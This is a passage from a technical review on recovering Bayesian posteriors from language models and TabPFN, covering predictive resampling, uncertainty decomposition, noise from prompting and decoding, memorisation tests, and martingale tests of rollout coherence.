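In regression or classification, the researcher chooses an input and tracks the model's prediction at that input as the number of examples grows, which avoids generating new inputs for Vₙ. The result is a distribution over the prediction's long-run value, which could be the probability that a patient with particular measurements has heart disease. A researcher who wants a posterior over regression coefficients still has to fit a regression model to such predictions.

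The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that systematic drift in the predictions dies out quickly enough. Upward and downward drifts may cancel, so this condition is weaker than the martingale property. The second is that the updates shrink at a steady rate. Fortini and colleagues assume the rate that holds for the coin, at which the posterior standard deviation falls in proportion to 1/√n. Their diagnostics on the coin networks were consistent with these assumptions, but they did not run the diagnostics on TabPFN, where random simulation error had overwhelmed earlier tests of stricter conditions.

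They measured coverage on TabPFN, or how often the 95% intervals contained the true probability over repeated datasets. The table gives results based on Vₙ for three synthetic processes with ten input variables, using 50 datasets per entry.

| Process | Coverage, 200 examples | Coverage, 1,000 examples | Average width, 200 examples | Average width, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
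| Dependent | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Poisson | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

With 1,000 examples, the intervals rarely missed the truth and were, if anything, too wide. Bands meant to cover the whole range of test inputs at once did worse with 200 examples, succeeding for between 48% and 88% of datasets. At the assumed rate, the widths should have fallen by about 55% with five times as much data, but they fell by 36% for the linear process and rose for the Poisson one, which raises doubts about that rate. Good coverage also does not show that the intervals reproduce TabPFN's implied posterior, because coverage measures how well TabPFN's uncertainty matches the world.

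On two classification tasks, TabPFN gave every class about the same probability at inputs far from the examples. These predictions hardly moved as examples accumulated, so the formula assigned little uncertainty to the underlying probability. Someone who knew nothing about that region would usually want it to assign high uncertainty. Fortini and colleagues note that this behaviour could still help in a search for new molecules by discouraging extreme candidates.

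The calculation takes a language model little compute. One pass through a list of 32 flips gives the prediction after every flip, whereas 1,000 rollouts of 450 flips require 450,000 predictions. However, the formula is very sensitive to small irregularities in the predictions, because it multiplies each squared update by k². Suppose that each of the 32 predictions has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.016, the variation that Chlon and colleagues found when they reordered worked examples. The estimated posterior standard deviation would rise from 0.058 to about 0.095, and the distortion would be much worse with 200 flips.

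Fortini and colleagues showed this sensitivity by adding noise to exactly Bayesian predictions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on the logit scale made a closely related variance estimate, taken from flip 2,000 onwards, about ten times too large. Independent errors matter far less in a rollout because they mostly average out over many flips. The theorem therefore seems better suited to smooth predictors such as TabPFN than to language models whose predictions vary with wording and order.

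### Variational bounds on reducible uncertainty

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know how much of the uncertainty in a prediction could be removed with more data. After the 32 flips, the uncertainty about the next one, measured by its entropy, is 0.672 bits. Someone who knew the coin's bias would still face 0.652 bits on average because the flip is random, so this part is irreducible, or aleatoric. The remaining 0.021 bits come from not knowing the bias and are reducible, or epistemic.

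Calculating this split directly requires the posterior. Jayasekera and colleagues, in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025), bound the two parts without sampling it. They add a further question to the prompt as a probe, let the language model generate possible answers, and measure the entropy of the original prediction after each answer. For a Bayesian model:

irreducible uncertainty ≤ average entropy after the probe

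reducible uncertainty ≥ entropy before the probe − average entropy after the probe

The inequalities hold because someone who already knew the parameter would learn nothing more about the original question from the probe's answer. The answer can therefore remove no more uncertainty than knowing the parameter would. Jayasekera and colleagues call the method variational because they search for the probe that gives the tightest bound.

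The tightness of the lower bound depends heavily on the probe. For the coin, one extra flip removes only 0.0006 bits on average, about 3% of the reducible uncertainty, and removing half would take about 34 flips. A regression offers more choice of probe. Suppose the coefficient's posterior and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, and we want to predict the output at an input of 1. The reducible uncertainty is then 0.50 bits. A probe at the same input gives a lower bound of 0.21 bits, and a probe at an input of 3 gives 0.43, because a larger input reveals more about the coefficient. The probe at 3 is better only if the model's predictions remain linear that far out.

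Jayasekera and colleagues tested the method on synthetic and real tasks and found that its estimates of reducible and irreducible uncertainty had the expected qualitative properties. These results support the method, but they do not show how close the bounds were to the true values. The method also does not recover the posterior itself, so it cannot be used to find the posterior's mean or shape.

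The bounds also assume that the model treats the probe's answer as evidence about a shared parameter. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to the next flip being a one, then 0.9 after a generated one and 0.1 after a generated zero. By the bound, at least 0.53 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty is reducible. That is correct for a Bayesian who expects the coin to be heavily biased in an unknown direction, but a model that merely tends to repeat the last answer would give the same numbers. In both cases the predictions after the probe average to the original 0.5, so checking that average would not distinguish the two.

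## Separating the model's uncertainty from noise in prompting and decoding

Recovered parameters vary from one fit or rollout to the next, and only some of that variation reflects the model's uncertainty about the parameter. The estimates can also change with the wording of the task, the order of the examples, the sampling temperature, the way the model writes numbers and the way the researcher handles unusable answers. A histogram of the estimates combines all of these effects, so its width alone does not measure the width of the posterior.

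### Variation between and within task descriptions

AutoElicit's 500 fits come from 100 task descriptions with five fits each. If θ̂ is a fitted coefficient and d is the description, the law of total variance splits the spread into two parts:

Var(θ̂) = Var(E[θ̂ | d]) + E[Var(θ̂ | d)]

The first term is the variation between descriptions, which measures sensitivity to wording. It would be zero if all the descriptions conveyed the same information and the model had one implied posterior. The second term is the average variation within a description, which includes posterior uncertainty if each repeat draws a fresh set of coefficients.

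Estimating the between part requires a correction. An average of five fits is itself noisy, so the 100 averages would differ even if wording had no effect. This noise contributes a fifth of the within variance:

between part = variance of the 100 averages − within part / 5

Suppose the five fits of one coefficient within each description have an average sample variance of 0.040 (using a divisor of four), and the 100 description averages have a variance of 0.018. Noise contributes 0.040/5 = 0.008 to the variance of the averages, which leaves 0.010 for wording. Wording therefore contributes 20% of the total variance of 0.050. Without the correction, its share would appear to be 31%, and it would appear to be 17% even if wording had no effect.

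A researcher with only one fit per description could not make this correction. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how rewording questions changes language models' scores, treats its estimate of the prompt component as an upper bound.

If the descriptions were independent, the estimate of 0.010 would have a standard error of about 26%. But AutoElicit's descriptions combine ten system messages with ten user messages. If the system message caused most of the variation, the estimate would depend on only ten versions of that message, and its standard error would be nearly 50%.

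Capstick and colleagues pool the 500 fits, but another of their experiments allows a similar split. They told GPT-3.5-turbo only that a target was linear in three features and asked for a mean and standard deviation for each coefficient, using 100 wordings of the prompt. The last column below follows from the other two if the ± figures are standard deviations and every wording has equal weight.

| Coefficient | Stated mean | Stated standard deviation | Share of variance due to wording |
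|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 ± 0.11 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 42% |
| Second | −0.32 ± 0.08 | 0.08 ± 0.06 | 39% |
| Third | 0.56 ± 0.26 | 0.14 ± 0.09 | 71% |

These are stated priors, and the split may differ for coefficients recovered from predictions. Still, nothing in the descriptions could justify different answers. Capstick and colleagues deliberately include this variation by defining the prior as a mixture over descriptions. That is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which wording to trust, but the mixture is wider than the distribution implied by a typical single prompt.

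*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) applies the same kind of split to answers to reworded questions and calls the variation between wordings epistemic. That label can mislead here because it usually refers to uncertainty that more data can reduce, and more examples don't necessarily make a model less sensitive to wording.

The within part includes variation from drawing new inputs for every repeat, as with the cubic predictor described earlier, so it is not purely posterior uncertainty either.

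### What a temperature of 0.1 does

A language model generates text by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The temperature T controls how random the draws are by raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At a temperature of 1, the draws follow the model's own probabilities. AutoElicit uses a temperature of 0.1, which raises each probability to the tenth power and turns a 60–40 choice into 98–2.

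A low temperature would badly distort rollouts. After 5 ones in 32 flips, the Bayesian probability that the next flip is a one is 0.176. At a temperature of 0.1, a model that assigns this probability would generate a one only about once in five million flips, so almost every rollout would consist entirely of zeros.

The effect on a numerical prediction is milder. If a model chose each number as a single token, with probabilities that followed a normal distribution, raising them to the tenth power would reduce the standard deviation to 32% of its original value. Suppose this happened to all the within-description variation in the worked example. The within-description variance would fall from 0.040 to 0.004. If the between-description variance stayed at 0.010, the overall standard deviation would fall from 0.22 to 0.12, and the share of the recovered posterior's variance due to wording would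 rise from 20% to 71%.

The actual reduction depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Ansari (2026) notes in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* that temperature acts on each token separately, so a researcher cannot adjust the probability of an entire number in one step.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random sources of variation, such as prompts and repeats, from fixed choices, such as temperature. Averaging over more fits reduces the error from the random sources, but researchers can see the effect of a fixed choice only by trying other settings.

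A low temperature can also magnify trivial differences. Ansari ran the same open models on two machines that stored numbers in different formats. At a temperature of 0.1, they usually gave identical distributions, but in 7% of cases they disagreed about the most probable answer, sometimes almost completely. If rounding errors can reverse a near-tie, a small change in wording probably can too. Some of the variation between descriptions at 0.1 may therefore come from slight preferences that the low temperature turned into near-certain answers.

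### Averaging over the order of the examples

The order of the examples in the prompt is another source of variation when recovering a posterior. In Chlon and colleagues' Bayesian prediction task, reordering the examples gave the predicted probability a standard deviation of about 0.07. The posterior for the 32-flip coin has a standard deviation of 0.064. If a researcher pooled estimates from different orders, and the two sources of variation were independent, the recovered posterior would have a standard deviation of about 0.096, which is 50% too large.

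*Order Matters* (2025) compares the effect of reordering the same examples with that of choosing different ones. Across 15 models, choosing different examples changed accuracy by a median of only 10% more than reordering them did. For GPT-5 Nano, reordering had the larger effect. A Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data would change its predictions when given different examples but not when the same examples were reordered, although accuracy is a coarse measure of such changes.

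Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order effect to the position numbers that a transformer attaches to its input. When they restarted the numbering at each example, the variance across orders fell by a factor of 21, while the log loss rose only from 0.616 to 0.636. But averaging over orders makes sense only when order carries no information. In a task where the first example carried special meaning, restarting the numbering raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

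Position numbers do not always produce large order effects. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a transformer trained specifically for Bayesian prediction. Reordering the datasets in its prompt changed its predictions very little. The average divergence between orders was 0.0002, compared with 0.005 between the model's predictions and the exact Bayesian answer.

For an ordinary language model, researchers can average the predictions over many orders. Chlon and colleagues proved that this cannot worsen the expected log loss relative to a Bayesian reference:

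average gap for single orders = gap for the averaged prediction + a term that is never negative

With 256 binary observations, the predictions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 were 0.020 bits from the Bayesian reference for single orders and 0.0022 bits when averaged over orders. The two figures swap the model and the reference in the formula, which matters little for gaps this small. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, averaging over 16 orders reduced the log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions, 319 of which were wrong in every order.

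Averaging predictions over all possible orders of the examples gives a result that depends only on which examples the prompt contains. This satisfies one of the two conditions for exchangeability given earlier, but not necessarily the other, which concerns how the model responds to new observations. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* approximates this average with random reorderings, and reports that adding a probe to the prompt then changed the original prediction less. It interprets this as the model's behaviour becoming more Bayesian.

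Averaging can also make a poor predictor look Bayesian. Suppose a model ignores everything except the latest flip, giving a one a probability of 0.9 after a one and 0.1 after a zero. Averaged over all orders of 32 flips with k ones, its prediction is:

0.1 + 0.8 × k/32 = (4 + k) / (8 + 32)

Averaged over orders, the model's prediction is exactly that of a Bayesian with a Beta(4,4) prior who has used all 32 flips. With 5 ones the average is 0.225, although the model never gives that probability for any single prompt. With 64 flips, the same calculation gives a Beta(8,8) prior, so the Beta(4,4) prior no longer fits when the number of flips changes. A researcher who averages over orders should therefore also report the variation across them and check that the fitted prior stays the same as the number of flips grows.

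### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

A language model may describe a distribution correctly but generate samples that do not follow it. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) showed this with biased coins. Llama-3.1-70B was good at judging whether 100 computer-generated flips came from a coin with a stated bias. But when the researchers asked it, in separate calls, to produce flips with a given bias, it produced too many ones. When shown those flips, the model often judged that they did not come from a coin with that bias.

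The error depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt stated only the probability of a one, the frequency of ones differed from the stated bias by 0.25 on average. With the best wording, which gave the probabilities of both outcomes, the difference was 0.12. With 100 flips per bias, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.03. The best wording varied by model, and reasoning before the answer did not reliably help.

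The error fell to 0.06 when Xiao and colleagues supplied a random flip and asked the model whether to accept or reject it. Similarly, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that Qwen3 and Gemini models failed to draw random digits or normally distributed numbers in independent calls. But when given a uniform random number, Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more weights could convert it into a normal one accurately enough to pass a statistical test, so they had failed at producing the randomness rather than at the calculation.

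Newer and larger models have the same problem. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. With 1,000 separate calls per distribution, ten models failed every test. When a model wrote all 1,000 values in one response, the median pass rate was 7%. Tests with this many samples can detect quite small errors, so a failure doesn't show how far off the samples were. Zhao and colleagues point out that more calls reduce random error but not bias.

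Instruction tuning seems to be a major cause. Ansari calculated the probability that open models with up to 8 billion parameters give each whole number when asked for a random one. In all 15 model pairs with usable answers, the tuned version was further from uniform than the base version. For numbers from 1 to 30, the tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 put almost all its probability on 17, while the base version was fairly close to uniform. The favored number varied by model, but tuned models generally avoided multiples of 10 and the two ends of the range. The narrowing also appears in answers to ordinary questions. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten answers from the tuned Qwen3-14B were all similar for 28.5% of questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

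These results don't measure the error in a recovered posterior, because the models were asked for random numbers rather than predictions from data, but they suggest a risk for rollouts. Gu and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro had its earlier samples in context, its digits were close to uniform overall but tended to move away from recent values. A coin rollout needs the opposite tendency, so the recovered posterior would be too narrow if the model balanced its flips.

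### Token probabilities, samples and stated distributions

When a model's token probabilities are available, a researcher can read a prediction directly instead of estimating it from samples. Estimating a probability of 0.176 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1,450 samples, whereas a direct reading has no sampling error.

Reading the probabilities doesn't remove the model's own bias. When Gu and colleagues asked the tuned Qwen3-8B for a random digit, it gave one digit 66% of the probability, while its base version gave no digit more than 14%. Ansari checked whether such concentration could come from a common decoding setting that discards the least probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, this setting moved a median of only 3.5% of the probability.

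Answers longer than one token are harder to score. Ansari added the probabilities of "17" with and without a leading space, because tokenisers usually treat these as different tokens. He also multiplied by the probability that the model would stop after the number, because otherwise the total for "1" would include cases where the model went on to write "17". *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that scoring 300 airport codes this way would take 300 to 900 passes through the model, and notes that most commercial services reveal only the few most probable tokens.

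If a model reasons its way to "heads" before answering, the final token may have a probability near 1 even if the same prompt often leads to "tails". Xiao and colleagues therefore counted sampled answers. For a reasoning model, sampling many complete responses is safer than using the final token's probability.

A researcher can also ask the model to write out its whole distribution. In *SimBench* (2025), which compares models with human survey and experimental responses, stated distributions were more accurate than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model tested. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that they also tended to be more accurate than samples, except for models trained specifically to imitate human behaviour. But these benchmarks measure how accurately models predict people, and a more accurate stated distribution may not explain the model's own predictions at all.

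### Number formats and unusable answers

Rounding is usually a minor problem in a regression. Rounding a model's answers to whole numbers adds a variance of about 1/12 to each prediction. With 25 inputs between −5 and 5, this gives a fitted coefficient an extra standard deviation of about 0.02. The calculation fails if the predictions vary by much less than one unit, because rounding would then make them all the same. The precision of the inputs may matter even less. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, rounded the numbers in Claude Opus 4.6's prompts to one, four or eight decimal places and found no effect on its accuracy.

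Unusable answers can be a bigger problem, because the answers left after discarding them may be unrepresentative. In Ansari's data, the base version of Mistral-7B appeared the most uniform of all the models, but only 2.7% of its probability was on valid numbers, so the result described a small fraction of its behaviour. Raising the temperature can make the problem worse. Gu and colleagues found that models often failed to put their answer in the required format at temperatures above 2.

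Missing answers can also look like certainty. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) records the spread as undefined rather than zero when repeated calls give fewer than two valid responses. A researcher recovering a posterior could do the same and also report the proportion of valid answers for each description and input.

### Recall of public datasets

Predictions may also reflect a dataset the model saw in training rather than the examples in the prompt. In *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), Bordt and colleagues introduced tests for such memorisation, and Capstick and colleagues applied two of them to GPT-3.5-turbo. In the header test, the model is given a dataset's column names and first rows, with the last row cut off partway, and has to continue the text. In the row test, it is given ten consecutive rows from elsewhere in the dataset and has to produce the next one. The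 scores measure how much the model's text differs from the real text, with 0 for an exact match.

| Dataset | Header test | Row test |
|---|---|---|
| Heart Disease | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Diabetes | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Hypothyroid | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The header score was 0.7 for the synthetic dataset, which GPT-3.5-turbo could not have seen. Capstick and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised the opening rows of two datasets but not whole datasets. They expect this memorisation to have little effect on the model's predictions, because they used random rows and rescaled most of the values. The row scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, since a plausible guess in the right format would also match many characters.

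Verbatim tests can miss other kinds of recall. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that these tests fail to detect contamination in two widely used datasets, Adult and Titanic, and provide no rule for deciding when a score is high enough to matter. Garnelo and Czarnecki instead remove every example of one class from the prompt and ask the model to label those rows. A method that learns only from the prompt would get them all wrong, because it has never seen the correct label. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the held-out breast cancer and iris rows almost perfectly, which shows that it used knowledge from outside the prompt. That knowledge could include general medical knowledge or the usual coding of the labels, as well as memorised rows.

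The AutoElicit recovery procedure uses randomly generated patients in its questions, so a model can't answer by reciting a memorized row, but it could still recall how the variables relate to the outcome. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that contamination effects appear when column names are meaningful, and Capstick and colleagues sometimes replaced the original names with more descriptive ones.

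Recall would also complicate the comparison with Bayes' rule. A model that had already learned from all 442 people in the Diabetes dataset should not update when 25 of them appear in the prompt, but the calculation treats those 25 as new. The difference would be hard to detect, because 25 new people would narrow that model's posterior by only about 3%. The recovered priors are centred near zero, which is some evidence that GPT-3.5-turbo was not relying heavily on recalled relationships.

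The infection dataset would have avoided this problem if it had not been private. For public data, a researcher could reverse the labels of the examples and recover the posterior again. The coefficients should move in the opposite direction from the prior if the model is learning from the examples, and stay much the same if it is relying on recall.

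## Testing whether the model's predictions are consistent with any posterior

Averaging over wordings and orders removes some of the noise in a recovered distribution, but the averaged predictions may still not fit any posterior. If a model's predictions change on average as it reads its own generated data, they violate the martingale property, and the model has no implied posterior over a fixed parameter. Falck and colleagues developed tests of this property that use rollouts.

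Falck and colleagues give the example of a 100-patient drug trial that is halfway through. The company asks a language model to generate the 50 missing outcomes, repeats this many times, and uses the results to decide whether to continue. If the model's average prediction for the 100th patient differs from its average prediction for the 51st, the decision depends on the order in which the company fills in the patients, even though the trial's design makes that order irrelevant. Falck and colleagues call this change in the average prediction an "introspective hallucination", because the generated patients carry no new information about the drug.

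### Three tests on rollouts

Each test starts from n examples and uses J rollouts of m further values, where zᵢ is the i-th generated value. The first test checks whether the average prediction stays constant:

T₁ = 2/(Jm) × Σ (g(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ₊ₘ/₂)), summed over all rollouts and over i from 1 to m/2

With g(z) = z, this statistic is the mean of the first half of the rollouts minus the mean of the second half, and it should be close to zero. The mean is enough for coin flips because it determines the whole distribution of a flip. For Gaussian data, Falck and colleagues also use g(z) = z², which is sensitive to changes in spread.

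The second test checks whether correlations between generated values stay constant:

T₂ = 1/(Jm) × Σ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) × zᵢ, summed over all rollouts and over i from 1 to m − k − 1

For a Bayesian model, the earlier two-flip formula gives the same posterior variance whichever two future flips we use. Suppose instead that a model repeats its last flip with probability 0.6. Starting from an even chance, its average prediction stays at 0.5, so it passes the first test. But two neighbouring flips are both ones with probability 0.30, while two flips separated by a third are both ones with probability 0.26. These probabilities imply posterior standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.10, respectively. T₂ with k = 2 would be about 0.04, which exposes the inconsistency.

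The third test concerns how uncertainty shrinks as the prompt gets longer. The researcher fits the parameter to each rollout and takes the interquartile range of the fitted values:

T₃ = 75th percentile − 25th percentile

For a regular model, this range should fall in proportion to 1/√n. Falck and colleagues made the rollouts half as long as the data. Truncation therefore widens the range by a factor of about 1.7 at every n, which leaves the rate unchanged. With a balanced coin, a Bayesian predictor's range would be about 0.16 after 50 examples and 0.12 after 100.

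The third test can catch failures that the first two miss. For example, Gupta and colleagues fitted coin-flip predictions with a discounted Beta formula, in which older flips count for less. After each flip, the formula's prediction p becomes p + (flip − p)/S, where S is the discounted total count. The average of this over the next flip is still p, so the formula has the martingale property exactly, even though its predictions depend on the order of the prompt. With the discount fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, S levels off at 8.4. The fitted proportions would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 after 50 examples and 0.28 after 100, while a Bayesian's would fall from 0.12 to 0.09.

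### Tolerances and statistical power

No language model will satisfy these equations exactly, so Falck and colleagues work out how large a violation is acceptable. The posterior mean does not shrink as examples accumulate, so errors in the average only need to become small. But the posterior variance shrinks at rate 1/n, so errors in the covariance must shrink faster than that.

Their coin-flip plots show a band of acceptable deviations with width 0.1/n, which is 0.002 with 50 examples. The posterior variance for a balanced coin is then 0.0047, so an error of 0.002 would still change it by about 40%.

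Sampling noise is a bigger obstacle. Falck and colleagues used 200 rollouts per setting and judged each statistic against 300 simulated sets of rollouts from a Bayesian reference model. For a balanced coin with 50 examples, an exactly Bayesian model would produce values within roughly these limits 95% of the time:

| Statistic | Rollouts of 25 flips | Rollouts of 100 flips |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ (average) | ±0.027 | ±0.014 |
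| T₂ (correlation) | ±0.009 | ±0.005 |

Even with the longer rollouts, the limits for T₂ are as wide as the posterior variance. Passing the second test therefore rules out large errors, such as the 0.04 from the model that repeats itself, but does not show that the recovered width is right. Narrowing the limits to ±0.002 would take more than 4,000 rollouts of 25 flips.

The first test is also much weaker on short rollouts. If the average drifts upwards by 0.001 per flip, the two halves differ by 0.0125 over 25 flips, which is within the limits, and by 0.05 over 100 flips, which is far outside them. A model can therefore pass the short test and fail the long one without changing its behaviour partway through.

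### Results from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Falck and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of GPT-3. These models date from 2020 to 2023, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

| Task | Examples | Rollout length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Most models passed, but GPT-4 failed at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Coin flips, same biases | 50 | 100 | Failures were more frequent |
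| Coin flips | 100 | 1,000 | Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B drifted towards ones |
| Gaussian values with mean −1 and variance 1 | 100 | 50 | Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Synthetic clinical records | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

The clinical task listed patients who had the disease with probability 0.7 if they had a fever and 0.3 if they did not. The researchers ran the coin-flip tests separately on the two groups. The smaller GPT-3 did badly throughout, even on short coin-flip rollouts, where results were otherwise good. Falck and colleagues expected this of a model with little ability to learn from a prompt.

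When the Gaussian mean was 0 instead of −1, models often appeared to pass the test over short rollouts, possibly because the test can't detect a pull towards zero when the mean is already zero. The test would also miss a pull towards 0.5 with a balanced coin, the only case Falck and colleagues used for the third test.

GPT-3.5 did better on the Gaussian task, but no posterior over the mean is consistent with its predictions under the stated likelihood. The prompt stated that the variance was 1, and uncertainty about the mean adds a little more, so a Bayesian's generated values would have a variance of at least 1. GPT-3.5's values had a variance of 0.711 (95% interval 0.680 to 0.742).

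In the third test, uncertainty shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few examples. An unusual prior is unlikely to explain this, because only a strong prior near the true bias would make the early estimates so narrow, and it would make the later ones narrow too. The choice among ordinary priors hardly matters at these sample sizes, since replacing the flat prior with Beta(1,11) changed the reference limits by only about 0.0001.

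In the first two tests, Falck and colleagues reordered the examples before each rollout, so the results average over order effects. In the third, they kept the order fixed within each run, because order effects would have widened the range. The model must be unable to distinguish its own values from the data. GPT-4's chat interface labels the model's messages, so the researchers requested one value at a time and pasted each one into the user's message.

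GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in the group, generally did worst. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 coin-flip sequences with randomly chosen biases brought it closer to satisfying the martingale property, but it still did not pass every check.

Newer work also shows that specialised training does not guarantee predictions consistent with a posterior. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. A Bayesian agent can use Thompson sampling, which draws a set of average rewards from the posterior and picks the option with the highest one. The transformers violated the martingale property in every setting where the researchers could test it, even when their decisions closely tracked Thompson sampling,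 so good decisions are weak evidence of a coherent posterior.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether predictions stay the same when the prompt changes but its sufficient statistic does not. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the parameter, such as the counts of ones and zeros. The transformation has to change the typical arrangement of the data, for instance by moving all the ones to the front, because randomly reshuffling data that were already in random order gives an average difference of zero for any model. The transformers failed this test too, and forcing them to ignore order did not remove the violations.

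### How small failures accumulate

A model could behave like a Bayesian at almost every step and still produce bad rollouts. If it departs from Bayesian prediction with probability p at each step, the chance of at least one departure in m steps is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

| Chance of failure per step | 25 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
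| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |

The formula assumes that failures at different steps are independent. A bad value may not ruin a rollout, but it stays in the context and affects every later prediction. Falck and colleagues gave this as a reason for keeping most rollouts short, since a test over a very long rollout would fail almost automatically.

But recovering a posterior requires long rollouts, such as the 1,500 flips that kept the truncation error below 1% for the 32-flip coin. For 95% of rollouts of that length to have no failures, the chance of failure at each step would have to be below about 1 in 29,000.

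To limit the effect of derailed rollouts, Falck and colleagues applied a standard outlier rule, discarding rollouts whose averages fell more than 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles. This is reasonable for a test of drift, but it makes a posterior's measured width too small, because the tails consist of unusual rollouts. If the averages were normally distributed, the rule would discard 0.7% of valid rollouts and make the standard deviation 3% too small. The rule also works only while derailed rollouts are rare. If each step had a 1% chance of failure, most 100-step rollouts would contain a failure, and the intact ones might look like the outliers.

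### Drift and stabilisation on multiple-choice questions

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions, a more typical use of a language model than coin flips. They asked a model to answer the same question up to 100 times in one response, with each answer staying in the context. Because each question had only four or five options, they could read the probability of each option directly at every step, which avoids much of the sampling noise in the earlier tests.

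Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues compare this to the burn-in period of a simulation. They found the same pattern in OLMo-3-7B and tried two ways to shorten the drift.

Two methods reduced drift. The first was to ask the model the question in the ordinary way several times, in separate calls, and put those answers in the prompt before the rollout began. The second was to fine-tune the model so that its average predictions a few answers ahead matched those further ahead, up to six answers into the future, with the later predictions as the target. Fine-tuning reduced drift more than adding seed answers did.

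The seeds also affect the accuracy figures for Llama-3.1-8B. For the models without fine-tuning, these figures come from average answer frequencies across rollouts.

| Method | TinyMMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts without seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Rollouts with 1 seed | 59.2% | 77.8% | 74.0% |
| Rollouts with 5 seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuned, with 1 seed | 62.3% | 81.5% | 78.0% |
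| Fine-tuned, with 5 seeds | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% |
| Question asked directly | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |

### Whether the stable belief is the original one

The unseeded rollouts converged, but to a different belief from the one implied by the model's direct answers. On CommonsenseQA, the direct answers were right 78% of the time and the rollouts 50%. OLMo-3-7B's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 57.4% on the same questions, so the problem was not specific to Llama.

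The drop could come from the drift or from the instruction to produce many answers, which may change even the first answer. Comparing the distributions of the direct answer, the first answer in a rollout and the later, stable answers would separate these effects.

Five seeds brought Llama's accuracy back to the direct figure. Kim and colleagues argue that seeding does not distort the model's belief, because averaging over all possible seeds gives the same distribution as using none. That would follow if the seeds came from the same prompt as the rollouts, but they came from the direct question. If the two distributions were the same, accuracy on CommonsenseQA could not differ by 28 percentage points with and without seeds. A simpler explanation is that the model continues whatever pattern of answers is in the prompt, in which case the seeded rollouts would mostly reproduce the direct answers.

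It is also unclear how to interpret the spread. Llama is prompted to assign a probability to each option, draw every answer independently and ignore its previous answers. A model that did this perfectly would have the martingale property, and every long rollout would end with the same frequencies. Its martingale posterior would therefore have no width, even if the model assigned 50% to each of two options. Any width measures how much the answers influence each other, not how unsure the model is about the question.

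Fine-tuning raises a similar problem because it changes the model whose belief the researcher wanted to recover. It also treats the later predictions as correct, so if they have drifted, it trains the model to start from the drifted belief. It is hard to tell whether this happened, because the published accuracies for fine-tuned models all include at least one seed.

Removing drift also does not reliably make the probabilities more accurate. On CommonsenseQA, using five seeds raised Llama's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.127 to 0.197. Fine-tuning with five seeds lowered it to 0.067. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for valid Bayesian inference but does not ensure calibration.

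They also note that a constant average prediction does not establish the martingale property. The model that repeats its last flip with probability 0.6 has a constant average prediction, but its individual predictions keep jumping between 0.4 and 0.6 and never settle on a bias. In *Weak convergence of predictive distributions*, Leisen, Pratelli and Rigo (2025) prove the stronger result that next-step predictions may never converge even if predictions for everything beyond a fixed delay stay constant.

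### When rollouts converge without the martingale property

Rollouts that fail a martingale test may still converge, because the martingale property is sufficient but not necessary for a limiting distribution to exist. Researchers who accept that limiting distribution as a generalised posterior can therefore use a condition weaker than the martingale property.

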